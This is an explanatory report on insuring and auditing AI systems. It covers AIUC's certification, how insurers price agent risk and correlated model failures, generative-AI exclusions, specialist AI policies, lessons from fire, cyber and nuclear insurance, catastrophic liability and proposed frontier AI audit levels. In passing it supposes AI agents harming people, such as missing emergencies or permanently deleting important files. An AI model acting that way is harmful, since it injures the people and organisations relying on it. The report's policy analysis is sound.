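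AIUC's actual share is not public, but the available evidence suggests that it is small. Kvist says that other insurers offer the cover, and TBPN Digest describes traditional insurers as backing the policy. AIUC also could not absorb a very large loss with its $15 million of starting capital. If one fault affected 1% of the three million agents on ElevenLabs's platform and cost $1,000 for each, the total would be $30 million. In its statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses that it gains when more companies buy third-party assurance, but does not mention insurance or any exposure to losses.

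A weaker form of the reply is more convincing. The insurers that pay the claims have a reason to check AIUC's work, and could stop accepting its certificates if certified agents failed too often. AIUC would then lose business even if it had never paid a claim. This pressure would take time, because insurers need a record of claims before they can tell whether failures reflect poor certification or bad luck. Insurers can also protect themselves without improving the tests, by setting low coverage limits or excluding the worst losses. They also have no financial reason to care about harm their policies don't cover.

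AIUC could settle much of the dispute by publishing its share of losses, the proportion of applicants who fail, and the claims record of certified agents. It could also let a separate organisation run the attacks. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", but its own scheme relies on one company for technical tests.

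## How do insurers price AI risk, and why do many exclude it?

Insurers price cover for an AI agent the same way they price cover for a warehouse fire. The underwriter imagines how a loss could happen, estimates how often it will happen and how much it will cost, and adds money for expenses and profit. With AI, insurers have little past experience to base these estimates on, and a single fault can hit many customers at once. Many have therefore sought to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while a few specialists sell separate cover for it.

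### From a missed emergency to a premium

Suppose an underwriter is considering the hospital's booking agent. One possible loss is a lawsuit from a patient's family after the agent misses a heart attack. If the underwriter puts the chance of such a claim at 2% a year and the cost at $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer must also pay its staff and brokers, and hold capital against bad years. If it wants claims to take 60% of premiums, it will charge $10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $16,700.

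The 2% chance is the least certain figure in this calculation. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the right premium could be from about $4,200 to $41,700. An insurer that charges $16,700 will lose money if the chance is 5%, because expected claims alone would be $25,000. If it charges $41,700 to be safe, hospitals with careful vendors will probably decline, leaving it with the riskiest customers.

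Past claims do little to narrow the range. If ten hospitals have used the agent for three years without a claim, the insurer has 30 claim-free hospital-years. But if each hospital had a 5% chance of a claim each year, that would still happen about a fifth of the time. Ruling out a 5% chance with 95% confidence would take about 60 claim-free hospital-years, and the vendor would have changed the agent many times by then.

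An underwriter can learn more by splitting the 2% annual chance of a successful claim into parts. Suppose again that the hospital receives 3,650 emergency calls a year. If the agent misses one in 1,000 of them, and one in 200 missed calls leads to a successful claim, the annual chance is roughly 2%. For the chance to be 5%, the agent would have to miss about 0.27% of emergencies, and 1,100 independent test calls without a miss would rule that out. Showing that the chance is only 0.5% would take about 11,000 clean calls. Fairly inexpensive testing can therefore rule out the highest estimates, but a vendor that wants the lowest premium has to pay for ten times as many calls.

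| Part of the estimate | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|
| Emergency calls a year | Call counts from the telephone system |
| Share the agent misses | Tests of the version in use, in the languages callers speak |
| Share of missed calls that lead to a claim | Records of how quickly staff review calls and ring patients back |
| Cost of a claim | Settlements for the same mistake by human receptionists |
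| How long the estimate stays valid | Update logs and retest results |

An audit of the vendor's procedures would help mainly with the third and fifth rows. Dawson, who works for the insurer Armilla, adds that past lawsuits are a poor guide to probability and severity because they mostly concern older, less autonomous systems.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller pricing formula. It multiplies severity, probability and the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses together. The result is divided by one minus the profit margin. Trout and colleagues consider the adjustment for simultaneous losses the most uncertain part. Red-teaming helps to estimate severity, and tests under ordinary conditions help to estimate probability. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from wider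 use of such tests.

### One model beneath a thousand customers

Insurance works because losses tend to average out across many policyholders. An insurer with 1,000 hospitals like this one expects 20 claims a year, costing $10 million in total. If the claims are independent, the total will usually be close to that. But many AI products run on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses connect to their software, so one faulty update could cause errors at thousands of companies in the same week.

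Statisticians measure this dependence by the correlation *r* between any two customers' losses. For *n* equal risks, each with variance σ², the variance of the average loss is

σ² × ((1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*)

The formula comes from adding the *n* separate variances to the *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of customers, each equal to *r*σ², and dividing the total by *n*². The first term in the bracket shrinks as the insurer signs up more customers, but the second does not.

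With 1,000 customers, the bracket is 0.001 if there is no correlation and about 0.101 if the correlation is 0.1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it becomes about ten times larger. In the hospital example, the standard deviation of yearly claims rises from $2.2 million to $22 million, while premiums bring in only $16.7 million. With that correlation, doubling the number of customers would reduce the standard deviation of the average loss by less than 1%.

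Even a correlation of 0.1 could mean a 1% chance each year of an update so bad that 46% of the hospitals make a claim. Claims would total about $230 million in that year and average about $8 million in other years, when the business would look very profitable. The insurer would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a bad update, so a decade of low claims would not show that its premiums were high enough.

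Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They identified dependence on a few models as a new kind of insurance problem, and found no publicly offered product that covers the combined losses across insurers. They suggested remedies such as industry pools, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop, but a bond would need an agreed measure of when a model has failed, and none exists yet.

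Errors can also multiply within one company. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims. Munich Re's *aiSure* says more generally that an AI system will keep making a mistake until someone finds and corrects it.

Some features of the market reduce the danger. Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building on them keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices, and is less useful when a model starts giving wrong answers without anyone noticing.

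For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion but concede that, without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a loss. The hospital could then argue with its insurer about whether the model failed to recognise an emergency or the vendor's instructions told it to keep booking. They could also disagree about whether 30 missed emergencies after one update count as one loss or 30, which affects how much the policy pays.

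### The end of silent cover

Until recently, most business policies neither named AI nor excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. A policy that covers injuries to visitors might pay when an AI system causes one, even though the insurer never considered that risk or charged for it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. That figure must be very rough, because they also say that many insurers don't ask their customers about AI.

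Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, which some property policies covered by accident. According to Leung and colleagues, the Lloyd's insurance market responded by requiring property policies to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses by 2020. The change for AI began in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

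*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, reproduces the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". The booking agent clearly qualifies. If its booking error led to a patient's injury, an insurer using CG 40 47 could refuse a claim that it might have paid if a human receptionist had made the same mistake. The hospital's malpractice policy might still pay, since Verisk wrote these exclusions for general liability policies.

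The meaning of "arising out of" is less clear. If the agent recognises an emergency and starts a handover but nobody picks up, the hospital could blame its staffing, while the insurer could say the injury would not have happened without the agent. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying in July that there was not yet a leading case on how courts would read the exclusions.

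The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, and even claims based on a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. They counted only three for Verisk's forms, but warn that a literal reading of those forms could exclude many more.

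*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents. It also reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. Despite the headline, these are records in state filings, not policies. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, which the insurer might then add to every policy or to none. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

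Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude an unpredictable risk may refuse the customer altogether. That argument is reasonable for a business that makes little use of AI and mainly wants cover for fires and falls, but exclusions don't help the hospital much if the agent is the risk it most wants to insure. McMullin expects exclusions to spread quickly, but thinks some insurers will hesitate because exclusions make policies less attractive, and that others will charge extra to cover the risk. In Britain, some insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

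An insurer that excludes AI will also learn little about how to price AI risk, because it pays no AI claims. Trout and colleagues support clear exclusions but describe them as a "market exit, with no clear path to re-entry".

### What Munich Re and Armilla sell

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few companies bought the cover at first. Munich Re's aiSure range covers guarantees that vendors give their customers, a company's own losses from AI errors, and lawsuits. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that underwriters first examine how the applicant built the model, including the training data and update process. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how often it will fall short, and charge lower premiums for better and more stable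 models.

The insurer Mosaic began selling a version for AI vendors in February 2026, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reported that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to other policies. Each policy states an accuracy target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic needs past data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes to judge whether the target is realistic and, later, whether the model has met it.

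This design suits tasks whose results can soon be checked, such as valuing a house that is then sold. It works poorly for missed emergencies, because a patient who goes elsewhere or dies at home may never appear in the hospital's data as an error.

Armilla, a Canadian company that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, started with a similar idea. Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, says that Armilla's liability policy would pay only if the system performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by falling from 95% correct answers to 85%. A single mistake would not be enough, so an agent that still handled 98% of calls correctly could miss a heart attack without triggering the policy. Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policy, said it would refuse to cover systems it judged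 too likely to break down.

Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and broadened its coverage. The policy now covers wrong decisions and improper tool use by agents, data leaks, damage to other people's property and some regulatory costs. The announcement does not state whether performance must still decline before the policy pays, so a hospital should ask before buying.

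These limits are generous compared with some older policies. In the Financial Times article, a broker describes a $5 million technology policy that might pay only $25,000 for AI-related losses. But Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for AI-specific policies at $50 million, and say the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much. In August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaced the cover that the exclusions remove. Leung and colleagues note that several AI policies come from the less regulated surplus-lines market, which can leave buyers with less protection if the insurer fails.

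### Claims data and regulators

None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied had a published record of how its claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability policies for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish losses for aiSure. Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that the product has claims experience, but outsiders can't use that experience to check prices.

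Public incidents offer a partial substitute. Leung and colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, a gradual decline in performance, but the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may be covering the wrong risks, although drift could be absent from public records because it is easy to miss and unlikely to make the news.

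Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found 978% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2021. The largest categories it mentions are patents (11.9%), copyright (11.2%) and privacy-related injury (10.2%), which are little help in estimating how often a booking agent will hurt someone. *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026) reported in August that one in five policyholders had filed an AI-related claim, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as AI-related. Chubb tells customers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or bodily injury. An insurer could therefore pay for an agent's mistake without recording that AI was involved.

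American regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues. The regulators' national association ran a pilot in twelve states from March to September 2026, but it concerned insurers' own use of AI rather than what their policies cover. Leung and colleagues want regulators to make insurers state clearly whether a policy covers AI risks. Trout and colleagues recommend that British regulators and Lloyd's set a date for ending silent cover, and that American regulators collect figures on AI policies sold and claims paid, as they already do for cyber insurance.

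### What insurers ask, and who sees the answers

Insurers gather evidence about AI systems in three main ways, each with different blind spots.

| Method | What the insurer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the AI does, how much it can do without approval, and who is responsible for it | Customers often answer wrongly, and answers go out of date |
| Tests and past performance data | How often and how badly the system fails | Results may not cover rare events or later versions |
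| Monitoring | Current use, blocked requests and changes in accuracy | Requires continuing access, often with help from the model's developer |

Questionnaires are cheap, and for many customers they may be all that an insurer can afford. They can have real consequences. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Willis found companies without documented AI governance face refusals at renewal. Brokers sell advice on AI governance, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters are too easily reassured.

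Specialists rely more on technical evidence, though not all of them want an audit. Testudo, which covers companies that use generative AI, promised customers a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". That makes its cover easier to buy but probably leaves it with less information about each system. Mosaic already monitors accuracy against its targets, but broader monitoring, in which a model developer would send insurers data on how customers use its models, is still largely a proposal from Trout and colleagues. This data would help an insurer notice a risky update between renewals, but it would also reveal details of those customers' business.

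Most of what insurers learn stays with the insurer, the broker and the customer. Armilla provides a system certification and a risk report with each policy, and says it draws on more than 500 evaluations. A vendor could show its report to the hospital, but Armilla does not promise in its announcement to publish the findings. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have usually guarded data that might help them set better prices, and have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

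Proponents of pooling anonymous incident data among insurers argue that this is easier for AI than it was for cyber insurance, because failure rates help attackers less than details of a security breach would, and the data loses its commercial value within months as models change. Major cyber insurers eventually formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021, but it provides its analysis to members. A similar body for AI could improve how insurers set premiums without giving a hospital any information about the agents it is considering.

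Buyers also cannot expect insurers to supply the missing evidence. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance mainly suits legal liability, and that insurers need a better-developed assurance industry before they can do much to support assurance. Premiums are hard to compare because vendors have little reason to publish them and the terms are rarely identical. If the same insurer quoted two vendors on identical terms, the lower premium would suggest a safer agent. A hospital would learn more by asking each vendor for its insurer's risk report and list of exclusions.

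## Does insurance make the insured safer?

A hospital may never learn what an insurer knows about its booking agent, but patients would still benefit if the insurer made the vendor more careful. Insurance can also make the vendor less careful, because a vendor that no longer pays for the harm its agent causes has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the vendor safer only if the insurer's demands increase its care by more than the cover reduces it.

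### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012; condensed version published by the Cato Institute), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often know more about risk than regulators do and have stronger reasons to reduce it. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer saves money on every claim it prevents. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals.

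Insurers have several ways to influence their customers. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for drivers who fit an anti-theft transmitter. Other insurers make precautions a condition of cover, send engineers to check how a landfill was built, or pay for research such as crash tests. They can also turn a customer away, or refuse to pay one who lied on the application. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts these activities into seven types, which include managing claims and dealing with public regulators. An insurer of the booking agent might offer a discount for retesting emergency calls after each update, and require someone to staff the handover line at night.

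Refusing cover is the least precise of these tools, because a blanket exclusion gives vendors no guidance on what to fix and no reward for being careful. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current AI exclusions as "regulating by withdrawal".

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, reply that insurers mostly limit damage that insurance itself causes. Suppose an uninsured vendor's agent misses 10 emergencies a year. The vendor buys insurance and tests the agent less, and the number rises to 14. The insurer then requires regular tests, and the number falls to 11. The insurer has prevented three missed emergencies a year, but patients were safer before the vendor bought the policy. Insurers work as regulators only if the number falls below 10.

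Sceptics doubt that insurers usually have the incentive or the data to make their customers safer. If an insurer pays to find a better precaution, a rival can copy it and offer the same customers a lower premium. Liability insurers also pay for lawsuits rather than for harm itself, so they may save more by hiring good lawyers than by hiring good safety engineers. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers can even gain from higher risks, because these increase demand for insurance, though other scholars dispute this. An insurer without good records of past losses may also not know which precautions work.

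The evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. But in another study, American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the same offer might do less for reckless drivers. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents.

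Trout, who now works for AIUC but did this research without its funding, concludes that insurers help most when companies would otherwise neglect a rare, severe risk and the insurer has a lot at stake with each customer. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, can reduce losses. The sceptical view fits better when an insurer has many small, varied customers and cannot observe how careful they are. On that reasoning, if a start-up selling AI booking agents has a $1 million policy, its insurer is more likely to assess it by questionnaire than to send an engineer.

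### Fire insurers and electrical wiring

In the late nineteenth century, electric lighting caused a new kind of loss for American fire insurers. They backed the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill, who opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894 that became Underwriters Laboratories. It first tested insulating materials, then wiring, fittings and fire protection equipment such as doors. A tester could overload a wire to see whether its insulation caught fire, or expose a door to a furnace and time how long it held.

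Insurers could learn from fires because a fire happens at a particular place and time and often leaves remains to examine. One burnt-out building might reveal little, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings could notice the same fitting in many fires. The laboratory could then reproduce the fault, and insurers could ask for a safer fitting. Every copy of that fitting would behave much like the one tested.

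Insurers also had a financial reason to pay for such work. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a fire-resistant house protects its neighbours. The owner gains nothing from protecting them, but an insurer that covers most of the street does, because it has fewer claims to pay. It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because building rules and fire brigades improved over the same decades.

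In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's founders Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building and punished recklessness. They think insurance can do the same for AI. AIUC's testing resembles the laboratory's because both start from failures that have already happened.

The analogy with a wire is weaker after the test, because an AI system can change every fortnight and people may try to trick it. The cause of a failure can also be harder to find. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, warn that if an attacker uses AI to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never know that AI played a part. If the booking agent misses an emergency and the caller dies at home, the agent's part in the death can be just as hard to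 trace. But an investigator could do better than with a burnt wire if the vendor kept the recording and the old version of the agent, because they could replay the call many times and change one thing at a time. An insurer could make keeping both a condition of cover.

### Questionnaires and ransomware

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this never happened. Most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had few records to learn from, and attackers changed their methods in response to new defences.

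Insurers also struggled to tell secure customers from insecure ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company required a second proof of identity at login. A company could honestly answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so a hospital that spent heavily on security could pay the same as a careless hospital of the same size.

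Surveys suggest that insurers changed some customers' behaviour. IT Security Guru's *Half of organisations with cyber insurance implemented additional security measures* (2023) reports on a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security professionals by Netwrix, a security company. Of the insured organisations, 22% had to improve their security to qualify for cover, and 28% made changes to reduce their premium. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023), which used interviews and workshops, found support for the claim that cyber insurance can improve security, but concluded that it helps only organisations that can get it. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' group, also says that insurers influence security. It cites a finding that 92% of the potentially covered losses that customers reported fell within their policies. This is good evidence that policies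 cover the losses they are meant to, but little evidence of whether attacks became rarer.

Other interviews reveal a drawback of insurance. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) drew on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and a workshop to study how insurers and lawyers shape the response to an attack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) used more than sixty interviews to examine lawyers' efforts to keep investigation findings confidential. The studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent. Schwarcz and Wolff add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. That may help the customer in court, but it deprives the insurer of the data it needs to work out which safeguards are effective.

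The survey and the interviews cover security practices and investigations. They do not compare attack rates at otherwise similar insured and uninsured companies, which would directly test whether insurance made anyone safer.

Ransomware attacks lock a victim's data until the victim pays. In 2019 and 2020, insurance claims for these attacks rose far faster than insurers expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout mostly blames the pandemic, because the sudden shift to remote work left companies exposed, but that can't be the whole explanation if the rise began in 2019. Claims and premiums later stabilized, and Trout points out that cyber insurance as a whole has been profitable. But an insurer can profit by charging the right average price even if it can't tell which customers are careful.

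Insurers also became stricter. According to Trout, they now agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity and software that watches computers for signs of attack. They also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual forms. Schwarcz and Wolff counter that many insurers still prefer questionnaires, for fear of annoying clients. Both accounts could be right, because it's much easier to require a few precautions that nearly everyone should take than to work out how much each customer's security is worth.

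Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history, with insurers again setting prices by a customer's size and industry, because few insurers have the expertise to examine an AI system and competition will discourage expensive assessments. They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests early. The United States did not pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, a decade after the meeting on insurance, and the reporting duties had still not taken effect in October 2025.

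Trout replies that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, so insurers need not wait for years of claims. He also argues that even crude prices are useful, because a developer whose premium rises with the number of people using its model has a reason to expand more slowly. But that incentive would be the same whether the model was safe or dangerous, and the booking vendor would still get no discount for staffing the night line. The record of cyber insurance gives more support to minimum requirements, provided that insurers know what to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on what to require for AI beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming.

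### What nuclear insurers could enforce

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance, which insurers would not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the resulting liability as strict (victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless), exclusive (only the operator is liable) and limited (the law caps the total). The cap and the single defendant made the risk small and clear enough for insurers to pool their money in a joint body, American Nuclear Insurers.

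This pool has more power over its customers than cyber insurers have over theirs. Operators must carry liability insurance, and the pool has a monopoly on some of the required cover, so an operator that dislikes the pool's inspectors cannot simply switch insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, sends operators recommendations and adjusts premiums according to an engineering rating.

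The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and to the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The threat of government action gave the private warning much of its force.

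Insurers also seem to have judged the risk fairly well. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one every four years versus one every 200. Trout says the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. He also reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. However, federal inspectors and the industry's own institute were working on the same plants, so the decline does not show how much the insurers contributed.

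Trout wants similar rules for frontier AI developers. They would have to insure against strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats civil nuclear power as the closest parallel among the industries it examines, though it recognises that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. A nuclear inspector knows what a meltdown is and which equipment should prevent it, but for AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over which events count as an insured "AI incident". The nuclear pool's leverage also came from law, and a voluntary AI pool would lack that legal backing.

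### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns, and an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. These limits don't matter for most accidents, because the company and its insurer can pay the full cost, but they remove most of the financial reason to be careful about a catastrophe.

In an invented example, a developer worth $50 billion has a $2 billion policy. Each year its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A new safeguard would halve that chance. The table shows what each party would lose in the disaster and how much the safeguard would save that party in an average year.

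| Who bears the loss | Loss in the disaster | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $50 billion | $25 million |
| Insurer | $2 billion | $1 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $448 billion | $224 million |
| Everyone together | $500 billion | $250 million |

If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, it is worthwhile for society because it saves $250 million. But the developer and its insurer together save only $26 million, so neither has a financial reason to pay for it. Doubling the insurer's limit would raise their combined savings by just $1 million. Real developers also care about their customers, staff and reputation, so they may spend more than this calculation suggests.

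An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent an even higher toll. The essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm done in a particular case. After a smaller accident, a court could charge the developer for the larger risk it took, while the developer could still pay. This would work only if a smaller accident happened first and reached a court.

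### Compulsory cover, pools and backstops

A developer that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure against it, so some proposals would make insurance compulsory. The premium would turn a remote loss into a yearly bill. Trout says this approach has improved outcomes for environmental risks, citing research by Judson Boomhower on drilling. Compulsory insurance also depends on liability, according to *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments published by the Institute for Law & AI. If nobody can sue a developer for a kind of harm, the developer's liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to prevent that harm.

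Trout warns against requiring every AI company to buy a small, general policy, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy cover for named catastrophic risks, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

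The main objection is that insurers may be unwilling to sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and he expects the market to fail for limits well below $2 billion. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A law requiring cover that no insurer offered would in effect ban frontier development, which Trout does not want. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection also applies, because insurers would not learn how to assess AI just because the law required developers to buy insurance. They might rely on lawyers and symbolic safeguards instead.

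Trout proposes an industry pool to address the shortage. He would prefer developers to form a mutual to insure each other, since they understand the technology and would all suffer from a disaster that turned the public against AI. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool like the nuclear one, though premiums would probably be higher.

A pool of frontier developers would have very few members. If five developers each paid 5% a year for $2 billion of cover, the pool would collect $500 million a year and need four years of premiums to pay one full claim. A flaw that several developers shared could produce several claims at once. The members might also be lenient with each other. Trout argues that no single company would control the board, but, as with Appia, that offers little protection against leniency they all want. He also concedes that where courts judge carelessness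 by comparing a company with its industry, any monopoly insurer can limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because developers would pay for the harm however careful their competitors were.

Governments can also pay for losses above what private insurers will cover. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national cover at least €500 million more, and a group of states at least another €300 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many insurers limited or stopped selling terrorism cover. Large construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover, and the United States government agreed to cover some terrorism losses.

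A developer that expects the government to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout considers funds that charge a flat levy the worst arrangement for safety, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The American oil spill fund, for example, charges a fixed tax per barrel. Cyber insurers have asked for a government backstop too, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it was unclear which attacks would qualify and what insurers should do in return. A government could charge riskier AI developers more and demand inspections, but officials would have to judge how dangerous each developer's systems were, with the same shortage of evidence that makes private insurers hesitate.

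## How deep must an audit of a frontier AI developer go?

Insurers and governments would have to find out which AI developers are riskier before they could charge them more. Published reports are not enough, because developers keep much of the evidence secret, sometimes for good reason. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent auditors inspect the secret evidence and publish their conclusions. Much of their proposal concerns how much an auditor must see before a sceptical outsider should believe the result.

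### What the auditor would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk. Someone might deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack. A model might do harm that nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files. Intruders might steal a model or its users' data. People's relationships with a system can also cause harm, as when someone becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

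Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This check is a weak test for slow changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because these rarely show up as incidents. The proposal deliberately leaves such changes out.

Auditors would look at the whole company, because a developer runs many models at once. Besides its public product, it may have research versions, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An accurate audit of the public product alone could still miss the riskiest system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It was available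 inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

Auditors could also misjudge a company's security if they examine only its public service, because the company might guard that service well but leave the servers that store its models exposed. The proposal therefore has auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and software. A large amount of unexplained computing time in the hardware records could mean that the company has trained a model it did not disclose.

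### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates in the table as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with selected documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal workings of key systems, sample logs, security records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
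| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every system, and any relevant person or decision | Several million dollars a year |
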